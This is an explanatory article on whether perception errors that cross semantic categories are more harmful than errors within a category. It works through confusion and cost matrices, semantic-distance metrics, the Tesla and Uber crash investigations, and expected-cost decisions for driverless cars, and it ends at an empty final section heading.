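# The safety impact of perception errors within and across semantic categories

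## What exactly is claimed about errors within and across categories?

Some researchers in computer vision claim that an error within a broad category, such as "vehicle", does less harm than an error that crosses from one broad category into another. They generalise from examples like a driverless car's software labelling a pedestrian as a car, which most people would call more dangerous than labelling a car as a bus. Cars and buses mostly keep to the road, and other drivers give them roughly the same room. A pedestrian can step off the kerb without warning and has no bodywork for protection.

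The rule is appealing because it would let an engineer judge a system's safety by counting the errors that cross a category line, without most of the work of estimating how much harm each possible mix-up would do. That work requires accident or clinical records and a lot of debate, while sorting labels into vehicles, people and animals takes an afternoon. The rule is hard to test partly because people can mean quite different things by it.

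### Classes, superclasses and the confusion matrix

A classifier is a program that takes an input, usually an image or part of one, and picks a label for it from a fixed list of classes, such as "bus" and "pedestrian". Most image classifiers today are neural networks that compute a probability for each class and pick the most probable one. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) points out that the standard training objective penalises the network according to the probability it gave the right class, regardless of which wrong class it picked.

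A class tree groups the listed classes into broader categories, or superclasses. For example, "car" and "bus" belong to "vehicle", and "pedestrian" belongs to "person". An error is within-category if the wrong label has the same superclass as the true one, and cross-category if it has a different one. With more levels in the tree, one can also measure how far apart two classes are, which gives a semantic distance. Whoever draws the tree often has more than one reasonable option. A cyclist could be grouped with pedestrians, as a person, or with motorcycles, as a vehicle.

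To see which errors a classifier makes, one runs it on inputs with known labels and tallies the results in a confusion matrix. Here is a small one, with made-up counts, for a test on 100 pedestrians, 200 cars and 50 buses:

| True class | Labelled "pedestrian" | Labelled "car" | Labelled "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 95 | 4 | 1 |
| Car | 2 | 180 | 18 |
| Bus | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Each row holds the objects of one true class, and the columns show how the classifier labeled them. Correct answers are on the diagonal, and all other cells are errors. Of the 35 errors, 28 confuse cars with buses and 7 confuse people with vehicles. Dividing a cell by its row total turns the count into a rate, and counts and rates can rank errors differently. The classifier labeled 18 cars as buses and only 10 buses as cars, but the test had four times as many cars, so the error rate was 20% for buses labeled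 as cars and 9% for cars labeled as buses.

An error and its reverse are in different cells, and they need not be equally bad. Mistaking a pedestrian for a car might lead a vehicle to pass too close to someone, while the reverse might only make it slow down too early. The distance between "pedestrian" and "car" in the tree is the same in both directions.

For harm, one needs a second table of the same shape, a cost matrix, in which each cell gives the harm to expect from one error of that kind. If $C_{ij}$ is the number of objects of class $i$ that the classifier labelled $j$, and $K_{ij}$ is the cost of one such error, the total expected harm is

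$$H = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij} K_{ij}.$$

Deciding how severe each error is is the hard part. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) simply assigns every possible mix-up between signs a severity level from 0 to 2. Reading a "Pedestrian Crossing" sign as "School Crossing" gets a 0. Reading "Speed Limit 30" as "Speed Limit 80" gets a 2, because the vehicle might speed up and crash. Both errors mistake one traffic sign for another, so they are within-category errors on a tree that has "traffic sign" as a superclass.

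### Wrong labels, missed objects and false detections

A confusion matrix covers only objects that have already been found. A car's camera captures a whole street, so the software has to find the objects as well as name them. Programs that do both are called object detectors. They draw a box around each object they find and label the box, so they can make other kinds of errors besides choosing the wrong label.

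Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, sort the errors by how well the detector's box overlaps a real object. They measure the overlap as the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. If the overlap is at least 0.5 but the label is wrong, the detector has made a classification error. If the overlap with every real object is 0.1 or less, the detector has reported something that isn't there, a false detection. And if no box accounts for a real object, the detector has missed it. (Three more types cover badly placed boxes, badly placed boxes with a wrong label as well, and second boxes on an object that the detector had already found.)

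*Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) still uses this scheme, applying it to blood smears. There, the type of error can depend on the annotation. By these definitions, when the detector reports a white blood cell as a parasite, the error is a wrong label if the annotators drew boxes around white blood cells and a false detection if they didn't.

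TIDE does not distinguish a wrong label that is close in meaning to the true class from one that is far from it. An earlier scheme by Hoiem and colleagues separated confusions with similar classes from confusions with other classes, which is roughly the division between within-category and cross-category errors. Bolya and colleagues left this distinction out of TIDE's basic scheme because someone has to define the superclasses by hand. They call such superclasses subjective and hard to define meaningfully for a dataset with over 1,200 classes.

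The rule about categories applies only to wrong labels. A pedestrian the detector missed has no predicted label to look up in the tree. An extra "background" row and column in the confusion matrix can record misses and false detections, but "background" has no natural place in the tree alongside vehicles and people.

In the most famous example of a cross-category error, a car supposedly mistook a truck for sky. On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit the side of a semitrailer that was turning across the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's public explanation, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology*, was that the driver never saw the trailer's white side against the bright sky and Autopilot never detected it. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates cite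 the crash as an example of a "non-human" error, although they otherwise use that term for labels in the wrong superclass.

However, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, found no record that the car had identified the truck at all, according to its *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The system did not detect the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object, so it gave no warning and did not brake the car, which was traveling at 74 mph.

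The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2017), gave much of the reason. Automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's chip recognised vehicles using a large dataset of their rear ends, and the side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target. The radar looked for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla.

One could object that classification still played a part, and it probably did. NHTSA notes that the designers built the object-classification software to avoid braking for nothing, and software of that kind will ignore some shapes that matter. But nothing in these findings involves the label "sky", and the images that the NTSB recovered from the car's camera held no information about the crash. On the evidence there is, the case is much closer to a missed object than to a confusion of classes. (It wasn't purely a failure of perception either.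 The NTSB gave as the probable cause the truck driver's failure to yield together with the car driver's inattention, due to overreliance on the automation.)

### Hazard, severity and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "dangerous", "severe" and "risky", which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. The standard vocabulary for electronics in road vehicles is the first part of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). As reproduced on the glossary page *ISO 26262 용어*, it defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by a system malfunction, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in the same way, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

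A wrong label is distinct from the hazard, severity, risk and cost associated with it. If a car labels a pedestrian as a parked car and keeps its speed while the pedestrian walks into its path, the hazard is the car approaching the pedestrian. Severity is how badly the pedestrian would be hurt. Risk also depends on how often the harm occurs, so a mild harm that occurs every day can carry more risk than a severe one that occurs once a decade. The cost in a cost matrix is the probability that one such error leads to harm, multiplied by the severity of that harm. Unlike risk, it does not include how often the error occurs.

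### Who says so, and in what words

The pedestrian, the car and the bus come from Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, who study what happens when an attacker alters images slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Their abstract is careful: the pedestrian error "may" bring about far more dangerous behaviour. Further on they drop the caution and write that "Mistakes across coarse classes lead to much more severe consequences" than mistakes within them. (A coarse class is a superclass.)

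The paper supports that sentence with examples. Mistaking a traffic sign for a pedestrian is said to be a major threat, while mistaking a bus for a pickup truck hardly matters, and mistaking a pine for an oak is less of a problem than mistaking a fish for a truck. These examples are intuitive, though the one about the traffic sign is less clear. A car that mistakes a sign for a pedestrian may brake for no reason, and how bad that is depends on the traffic behind it. The claim about consequences is a premise of the work, and the experiments don't test it. They measure how often an attack changes a label to one in a different category, using two standard collections of small photographs, and involve no cars or patients.

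Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates make the same division in different terms. They call an error "human-like" if the true and predicted labels share a superclass and "non-human" if they don't, and they describe non-human errors as severe, dangerous and high-risk. Their main safety metric is superclass accuracy, the share of inputs whose predicted label is in the right superclass. They conflate errors that a person would not make with errors that do harm. They partly acknowledge that these can differ, noting that people do make some of the "non-human" errors in their skin-lesion data, but reply that the method still works because it targets harmful errors.

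In the skin-lesion data, harm does follow the categories, because the superclasses, "benign" and "malignant", were drawn according to harm. Ma and colleagues similarly say that users may build their own hierarchy to deal with sensitive mistakes. This is sensible, but the more closely the categories follow the consequences, the less there is to test, because the rule that errors across categories are more harmful becomes true by construction. The rule is informative when the categories come from meaning alone (a bus is a kind of vehicle, a cat is a kind of animal) and harm turns out to follow them. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also test categories based on meaning, using cat and dog breeds with species as the superclass. Of 4,280 errors, 1,843 crossed from one species to the other, and the paper calls these severe even though mistaking a cat for a dog injures nobody.

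### Three readings of "worse"

Even after everyone has agreed on a tree, "cross-category errors are worse" can mean at least three things:

1. The average cross-category error costs more than the average within-category error.
2. Cross-category errors add up to more harm than within-category errors do.
3. Every kind of cross-category error costs more than every kind of within-category error.

These claims are easy to confuse, and a simple calculation shows why they should be kept separate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors. The harm values assigned to these errors are invented and in arbitrary units.

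| Kind of error | Number | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-category, cheap | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Within-category, expensive | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cross-category | 90 | 10 | 900 |

The 910 within-category errors do 1,900 units of harm, or about 2.1 each, while the 90 cross-category errors do 900, or 10 each. The claim about averages is therefore true here, by a factor of almost five. The claim about totals is false, since the within-category errors do more than twice as much harm. The claim about every pair is also false, because the most harmful kind of error in the table, at 100 units, is within-category. A real example might be reading a 30 speed-limit sign as 80.

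The claim about every pair implies the claim about averages, but not the one about totals. Suppose the ten severe within-category errors are removed and the number of mild ones rises from 900 to 1,000. Every cross-category error then does ten times as much harm as any within-category error, but the within-category errors still do more harm in total, 1,000 against 900, because there are so many of them.

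The claim about averages also depends on how often each error occurs. If the costs in the table and the category tree stay the same but the number of high-cost within-category errors grows from 10 to 90, the two averages become equal, at 10 each. With any more of these errors, within-category errors are worse on average. A different mix of objects or mistakes is enough to cause this shift.

Which reading matters depends on what one wants to do. Someone who must guess how bad an error was, knowing only that it crossed a category line, needs the claim about averages. Someone deciding which group of errors to work on first cares more about totals and how hard each group is to fix. The claim about averages can be true without making superclass accuracy a good stand-in for safety. Suppose one team removes all 90 cross-category errors from the imaginary system and another removes only the ten severe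 within-category ones. The first team's system then has perfect superclass accuracy and a remaining harm of 1,900, while the second's has the same superclass accuracy as before and a remaining harm of 1,800.

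## How is semantic closeness measured, and how often do errors cross categories?

Superclass accuracy counts all cross-category errors equally, so labelling a car as a pedestrian is no worse than labelling it as a mushroom. For a finer measure, researchers use semantic distance, which they calculate from a class tree with many levels. For everyday objects, the tree is usually WordNet, a hand-built English dictionary that places each noun under a more general one. For example, "car" is under "motor vehicle" and, several levels higher, "artifact". ImageNet, the photo collection used in most of the experiments below, takes its classes from WordNet. For animals and plants, researchers mostly use the biological taxonomy.

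### Two measures on one small tree

Here is a tree for five road users:

- road user
  - vehicle
    - motor vehicle
      - car
      - bus
    - cyclist
  - person
    - pedestrian
    - road worker

The distance between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both. For "car" and "bus" that ancestor is "motor vehicle", and for "car" and "pedestrian" it is "road user". An ancestor's height is the number of steps from it down to the furthest class below it.

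Wu-Palmer similarity looks at depth instead, which is the number of steps down from the top of the tree. If $\ell$ is the lowest common ancestor of classes $a$ and $b$, then

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{depth}(\ell)}{\text{depth}(a) + \text{depth}(b)}.$$

Identical classes score 1, and classes that share no category below the top of the tree score 0. "Car" and "bus" are each three steps below the top, and their closest shared category, "motor vehicle", is two steps below it, so their similarity is (2 + 2)/(3 + 3) = 4/6.

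| Pair | Lowest common ancestor | Height | Wu-Palmer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, bus | motor vehicle | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pedestrian, road worker | person | 1 | 0.50 |
| Car, cyclist | vehicle | 2 | 0.40 |
| Car, pedestrian | road user | 3 | 0 |
| Cyclist, pedestrian | road user | 3 | 0 |

The top two pairs have the same height but different similarities because, on this tree, "motor vehicle" is a more specific shared category than "person".

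Wu and Palmer introduced the measure in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection* to help choose the right Chinese verb for an English one. *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011) reports a correlation of 0.80 between the measure and human similarity ratings of noun pairs, though most of those pairs were of dissimilar things. More recently, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* to give a model more credit for mistaking a warbler for a thrush than for a fungus.

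"Cyclist" could just as reasonably be placed under "person" instead of "vehicle". This would change how errors are measured, even with the same road scene and classifier output. Labelling a cyclist as a car would become a cross-category error, with its height rising from 2 to 3 and its similarity falling from 0.40 to 0. Labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian would become a within-category error, with its height falling from 3 to 1.

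Even on the same tree, papers measure distance differently. *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the number of steps between the two labels, and also an "LCA error", which is the longer of the two paths from the labels to their lowest common ancestor. For the cyclist and the pedestrian on the original tree, the path is 4, the LCA error is 2 and the height is 3. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds "sibling accuracy", the share of predictions that have the same parent as the true class, and "cousin accuracy", the share that have the same grandparent. Object detectors can also be evaluated with hierarchical average precision. Distances from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking both the tree and the definition.

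### Closeness in text and in pictures

Learned embeddings offer a way to measure semantic distance without a tree. An embedding represents each class as a list of numbers, or a point in space, and the distance between two points represents the difference between the classes. DeViSE, an image classifier from 2013, took its embeddings from a model trained on Wikipedia, which placed words near each other if they appeared in similar contexts. This saves the work of building a tree, but words that appear in similar contexts can name different kinds of things, such as "car" and "driver", a vehicle and a person.

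Visual similarity is a third notion of closeness, and it probably drives most errors, since a classifier has only the picture to go on. The three notions overlap a good deal. Buses look more like cars than like people, and related birds tend to look alike. But the notions sometimes differ. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that WordNet files the rock beauty, a reef fish, under "butterflyfish", while biologists put it in the angelfish family. Visual similarity can also differ from category membership, as with a mannequin, which looks like a person but isn't a kind of person.

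In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to keep their errors close to the correct answer on a tree of species, then repeated the training with the classes shuffled at random around the tree. On the shuffled tree, the wrong answers were much further from the correct ones. So a network can learn to respect a tree fairly well if the tree roughly follows appearance, but badly if it doesn't. This matters for a tree that groups classes by how harmful it is to confuse them, because such a tree may not follow appearance. Bertinetto and colleagues warn that the data may limit how well a network can learn relationships chosen for a particular application.

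### "Mistake severity" and what it costs in accuracy

The same paper is the source of the measure that most later work calls "mistake severity". It is the height, in the class tree, of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted classes, averaged over the misclassified images. Severity here counts levels in the tree, and none of these experiments measured any harm.

In the paper's motivating example, a driverless car that labels a lamppost as a tree makes a less serious error than one that labels a person as a tree. That is surely right, but WordNet puts both people and trees under "organism" and lampposts under "artifact". In the full WordNet hierarchy, a person is therefore closer to a tree than a lamppost is, so the measure ranks the two errors in the wrong order.

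What the measure can do is show whether errors stay near the true class, and Bertinetto and colleagues had a good reason to look. Image classifiers had improved enormously on ImageNet, but when they plotted the errors of well-known networks by tree distance, the mix of near and far errors had hardly changed. (The organisers of the ImageNet competition had dropped a tree-based score years before, because it ranked the entries in the same order as plain accuracy did.)

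They tried two changes to training. Where standard training looks only at the probability of the true class, their "soft labels" tell the network to give some probability to related classes as well. If $C$ is the true class and $d$ is the height of the common ancestor divided by the height of the tree, the target for class $A$ is

$$y_A = \frac{e^{-\beta d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta d(B,C)}}.$$

A large $\beta$ puts nearly all the weight on the true class, as in standard training, while a small $\beta$ spreads it over neighbouring classes. The other method, hierarchical cross-entropy, splits the probability of "car" into a chain (vehicle, then motor vehicle given vehicle, then car given motor vehicle) and penalises errors near the top of the tree more than errors near the bottom. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how much more.

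They tested both on tieredImageNet-H, which has 608 ImageNet classes arranged in a tree of height 13, and on iNaturalist'19, which has 1,010 species arranged in a tree of eight levels. The network was a ResNet-18, which was small even at the time. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's most probable label is wrong.

| Dataset and training | Top-1 error | Mean distance, errors only | Mean distance, all images |
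|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H, standard | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| tieredImageNet-H, soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| tieredImageNet-H, hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| iNaturalist'19, standard | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist'19, soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |
| iNaturalist'19, hierarchical, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |

In the last row, the average error got slightly closer to the truth without an increase in the error rate. In every other row, the average error got closer to the truth but the error rate rose, by more than eleven percentage points in one case. Bertinetto and colleagues describe this as an inherent tension between the two goals and present their methods as the best available trade-offs.

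### An average can fall without any error getting better

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, think that much of this trade-off is an illusion. If a classifier makes 100 errors with a mean distance of 3, and retraining adds 50 errors at distance 1 without fixing any of the old ones, the mean falls to (300 + 50)/150, or 2.33. Measured severity has dropped by more than a fifth, although the classifier now gets 50 images wrong that it used to get right. In general, adding errors lowers the mean whenever the new errors are milder on average than the old ones.

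This is arithmetically possible, and Karthik and colleagues found that it also happens in practice. When they retrained the networks and sorted the errors by distance, the tree-trained networks made roughly as many far errors as the standard network and many more near ones. When distance was averaged over all images, with a correct answer counting as 0, none of the earlier methods was significantly better than standard training. The last column of the table above shows the same result for the stronger settings.

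*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) reports an extreme case from rerunning the earlier methods on iNaturalist'19. A soft-label network had the lowest "severity" of all, 1.82 against 2.39 for standard training, but it misclassified 74.7% of the images, compared with 36.4% for standard training.

Karthik and colleagues' own method changes how the classifier picks its label, without changing its training. It uses the network's probabilities to choose the label with the smallest expected distance from the true one. On the road-user tree, suppose the network gives 0.4 to "pedestrian", 0.3 to "car" and 0.3 to "bus". The usual rule picks "pedestrian". The expected distance is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5 for "car", so the new rule picks "car" (or "bus", which ties with it).

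This makes sense as a guess about the object's kind, since it is more likely than not a vehicle. It looks terrible as a safety decision, because tree distance is the same in both directions. If the cost matrix made labelling a pedestrian as a vehicle ten times worse than the reverse, the same rule would pick "pedestrian". The method accepts any cost matrix, so the problem is filling it with tree distances. In practice, the rule seldom changes the chosen label. Karthik and colleagues prove that it can't do so when the top probability is above 0.5, which is the case for many images because modern networks tend to give their top label a high probability. The rule mainly reorders the runners-up.

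Garg and colleagues then pointed out that averaging over all images also has a weakness. Correct answers count as zeros, so a classifier can improve its score just by making fewer errors, whatever those errors are like. Their test is stricter, and I think fairer, because it holds the number of errors constant and measures whether the total distance falls.

By that test, their own method helps slightly. It trains extra classifiers for the broader categories on the same internal features as the main classifier, and penalises contradictions between the levels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, top-1 error stayed at 22.3% while the mean distance of errors fell from 2.35 to 2.24. On iNaturalist'19, error stayed at 36.4% and the distance fell from 2.39 to 2.28. On tieredImageNet-H, the change in distance from 7.05 to 7.03 was within the noise. Training can therefore bring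 errors closer without adding new ones, but it reduced the mean distance by at most 5% on these datasets.

### How often ordinary errors cross

Most errors on ordinary photographs stay within a broad category. How large the majority is depends heavily on who drew the categories.

Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, grouped 253 ImageNet classes into ten superclasses, such as "dog", "bird", "car" and "truck". A network trained to name only the superclass was right 96.52% of the time, and a network trained to name the exact class was right 71.18% of the time. Dividing the two error rates, 3.48 by 28.82, gives a rough estimate that 12% of the exact-class errors fall in a different superclass. The estimate is rough because the rates come from two separate networks, and the 253-way network may not confuse superclasses as often as the ten-way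 one. The 96.52% is also a little uncertain, because the paper's confusion matrix, weighted by the number of test images, gives 95.7%, which would raise the share to 15%. Both estimates are far below the roughly 73% expected if the wrong labels were picked at random from the other 252 classes.

The confusion matrix also shows that the number of crossings depends on how classes are grouped. The network labelled 17.7% of trucks as cars and 8.4% of cars as trucks, and all of these errors count as crossings because "car" and "truck" are separate superclasses here. Merging the two into "motor vehicle" would remove about a fifth of all crossings, even though the network's predictions would stay the same.

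Peychev and colleagues used much narrower groups to sort the errors of 962 ImageNet models. They made 161 superclasses by hand, grouping classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. Errors within a superclass made up as much as 88% of a model's errors on organisms, but no more than 50% on artifacts. For one strong model, ViT-3B, 224 of 378 errors (59%) were within a superclass. The remaining 41% is nearly three times the estimate from Wen and colleagues' ten broad groups, and close to the 43% that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates found for cats and dogs.

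Many of those outside errors are understandable. In 49 of the 378 cases, the picture showed something that ImageNet has no class for, and the model named a close relative of it. In another 31, the model named an object that often appears alongside the true one, as when a model answered "ski" for a ski mask in front of mountains. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) divided ImageNet into 11 superclasses and found that both people and a ResNet-50 often confused a group of superclasses that are quite different in meaning. The paper compared these confusions with how often the objects appear in the same photograph.

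Dataset labels also inflate the count of cross-category errors. A photo of an ox in front of a barn carries the single label "ox", so a model that answers "barn" appears to have confused an animal with a building. A panel of experts reviewed 676 supposed mistakes by top models and found that 298 were correct, ambiguous or due to an error in the original label. Studies that count cross-category errors without this kind of review will include some correct answers among the most serious errors.

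Peychev and colleagues found that the share of errors they could not explain fell quickly as accuracy rose, and faster for models trained on more images. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the mix of near and far errors had barely changed. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since an error like "ski" is far from the correct label on WordNet but counts as explained in the newer study. The newer study also includes much stronger models, so some of the improvement is probably real.

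The evidence on how often errors cross categories is mostly indirect for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, which answer questions about images in words. Rayeed and colleagues asked 18 openly available models to identify organisms at eight levels of the taxonomy. On average, the models got the phylum right 72.5% of the time and the scientific name 12.3% of the time. Dividing the phylum error rate by the name error rate, as before, suggests that about 31% of the wrong names came with a wrong phylum. BioCLIP-2, a specialist model for species, scored 92.5% and 54.4%, which gives about 16%. Half of the images showed chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so a model could get the phylum right 50% of the time by always answering "chordate".

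The division is even less reliable here, because these models answer each level as a separate question and their answers often disagree. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) describes it as common for a model to name the right species but the wrong family. In *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025), even with easy answer options, the share of images for which a model got every level right was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the finest level, and for some models the gap reached 40 points on plants. When a model gets the species right and the family wrong, the result counts as crossing categories if the family comes from the model's own answer, but as no error if the family is looked up from the species. An ordinary classifier with a fixed list of classes can't produce this inconsistency, because its superclass follows from its label.

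The best models now rarely mislabel objects in everyday scenes. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them film frames of people interacting. They found that recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, had almost stopped misidentifying the objects that matter to a description. They did not sort the remaining errors by category, and 200 images would hardly have been enough to do so, since a model that made no errors on them could still get one in 70 wrong on other images. All of these figures are also for images that nobody had tampered with, and an attacker can choose which errors to cause.

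## How does a wrong label turn into harm?

A wrong label can hurt someone only by changing what a machine or a person does. If a driverless car mistakes a pedestrian for a van, the result depends on how the rest of the software uses the label "van". In some designs, and at some moments, the software doesn't use the label at all.

### What the label changes between camera and brakes

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design of self-driving software as four parts that run in sequence: perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception finds the objects around the car, labels them and tracks them. Prediction estimates where each one will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path that avoids those places, and control turns the path into steering and braking.

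Tracking links the detections of one object over time, which gives its speed and heading. In principle this needs only positions and times. Class matters more in prediction, since a person and a van at the same spot and speed may do different things next.

The best-documented example is the software in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software used an object's label to decide what goal, if any, to give it. An object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane generally got the goal of driving along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's past positions to generate several possible paths. Objects labeled "other" got no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

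The final check for collisions may not use an object's class. Shah and colleagues' planner treats each road user as a rectangle with a predicted position and a spread around that position. It keeps the automated vehicle out of every place the rectangle could reach with a chosen probability. Labelling a bus as a car affects this check only if the wrong label has already changed the prediction. A planner that kept a wider gap from people than from cars would also use class in this check.

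### Expected cost

The expected cost per object is the total harm $H$ from the first section, divided by the number of objects. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, writes it in a form that separates how common each class is from how often the classifier gets it wrong:

$$EC = \sum_i \sum_j P_i \, R_{ij} \, K_{ij}.$$

$P_i$ is the share of objects that belong to class $i$, $R_{ij}$ is the share of class $i$ objects that the classifier labels $j$, and $K_{ij}$ is the penalty for that label, which is zero when the label is correct. Keeping $P_i$ and $R_{ij}$ separate is useful because a test set rarely has the same mix of objects as the road. An engineer can keep the error rates $R_{ij}$ from the test and set $P_i$ to the class frequencies she expects in use.

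Some familiar scores are expected costs with a particular cost matrix. Ferrer shows that if every error costs 1, the expected cost is the ordinary error rate. Similarly, if every cross-category error costs 1 and every within-category error costs 0, the expected cost is one minus superclass accuracy. Anyone who uses superclass accuracy as a safety score has therefore chosen this rather extreme cost matrix.

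*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) derives from decision theory that a score must be a weighted sum of the cells of the confusion matrix, with weights that don't depend on the values in those cells. *Mistake severity*, the average tree distance of the errors alone, breaks this condition because it divides by the number of errors. A classifier could therefore improve its mistake severity by making extra mild mistakes.

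Someone still has to set the costs, and Ferrer advises doing so with experts in the task. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) calls this difficult and subjective, since a clinician and a patient may put very different costs on the same wrong diagnosis. It also notes that people usually avoid the problem by using scores that implicitly treat both kinds of error as equally costly.

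### When a confusion adds no harm

For a machine that acts on its labels, part of the cost matrix follows from how the machine responds. Suppose the planner receives one label per object and has a fixed response to each label in a given situation. Let $a(j)$ be what the car does when the label is $j$, and let $c(i,a)$ be the harm to expect when the object is really of class $i$ and the car does $a$. With the right label the expected harm is $c(i,a(i))$, and with the wrong label $j$ it is $c(i,a(j))$. The error is responsible for the difference:

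$$K_{ij} = c(i,a(j)) - c(i,a(i)).$$

If the car responds to both labels in the same way, then $a(i) = a(j)$, the two terms are equal and the error adds no harm. This is true however far apart the classes are in a tree. A deer and a sofa are far apart in WordNet, but a car should brake for either one lying in the lane ahead, and if it does, confusing them adds no harm. Speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 are closely related classes, but confusing them can cause harm because they call for different speeds.

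Classes like the deer and the sofa are action-equivalent if, in the situation at hand, the system should respond to them in the same way and does. Both conditions matter. A badly designed planner might drive on whether the label is "car" or "pedestrian". Confusing the two would then add no harm, because the correct label wouldn't have saved anyone either. The fault would lie with the planner, so fixing the classifier wouldn't help.

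Whether two labels are equivalent also depends on the situation. A car and a bus may call for the same response in moving traffic, but not when the bus has stopped to let children off. The response also has to be the same for as long as the wrong label lasts. "Deer" and "sofa" may both lead the vehicle to brake at first, but they aren't equivalent if "sofa" leads it to steer around the object a second later on the assumption that the object won't move.

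Confusing two labels that lead to different actions doesn't always cause harm, because the actions can be equally safe, as with stopping behind an obstacle and changing lanes to pass it. But an engineer who knows what the planner does can quickly rule out confusions between labels that lead to the same action.

### A worked example

Suppose a car detects an object at the roadside and can either keep its current speed or slow down. Keeping its speed carries a loss of 0 if the object is a car or a bus and 100 if it is a pedestrian. Slowing down carries a loss of 1 whatever the object is. The perception system assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "car", 0.3 to "bus" and 0.1 to "pedestrian".

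| Action | Cost if car | Cost if bus | Cost if pedestrian | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected cost of proceeding is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the car should slow down. The general rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost under the class probabilities. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) calls this the Bayes decision.

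Many classifiers pass on only the most probable label, which here is "car". A planner that treats this label as certain will proceed, even though the expected loss from proceeding is ten times that of slowing down. "Car" was the best single guess, but it leaves out the 10% chance of hitting someone.

With these values, slowing down is the better choice whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.01. Swapping the probabilities of "car" and "bus" would change the top label but not the decision. Moving almost all of the pedestrian's probability to "car", leaving only 0.005, would keep the same top label, but slowing down would no longer be the better choice.

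(The threshold depends on the invented costs. A car that slowed for everything with a 1% chance of being a person might hardly get anywhere in a city. If slowing down cost 5, the threshold would be 5%.)

Ferrer and Ramos argue that somewhat inaccurate probabilities are still useful as long as they lead to good decisions. In this example, any value above 0.01 for "pedestrian" leads to the same decision as 0.1, but an overconfident network that reported 0.001 would lead to the wrong one. Perception can also pass on the set of classes it can't rule out, a middle option between one label and all the probabilities.

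The same costs give a cost matrix for a planner that instead receives a single label and proceeds if it is a vehicle or slows if it is a pedestrian. Confusing a car with a bus costs 0. Labelling a pedestrian as a car or a bus costs 100 − 1 = 99, and labelling a vehicle as a pedestrian costs 1 − 0 = 1. In the small confusion matrix from the first section, 28 errors confused cars with buses, 5 labelled a pedestrian as a vehicle and 2 labelled a car as a pedestrian. The total cost is 0 + 495 + 2 = 497, or 1.42 per object.

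The rule about categories works well here, since all of the harm comes from errors that confuse people with vehicles. However, 5 of these 7 errors cause nearly all of it.

On a motorway, the same classifier might meet 949 cars, 50 buses and 1 pedestrian in every 1,000 objects. Mislabelled pedestrians would then cause about 5 units of harm per 1,000 objects on average (0.05 × 99), and cars mislabelled as pedestrians about 9.5 (949 × 0.01 × 1). The needless slowing now does more total harm than the dangerous error, although the error rates and the cost matrix are unchanged.

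### Errors that overstate danger and errors that understate it

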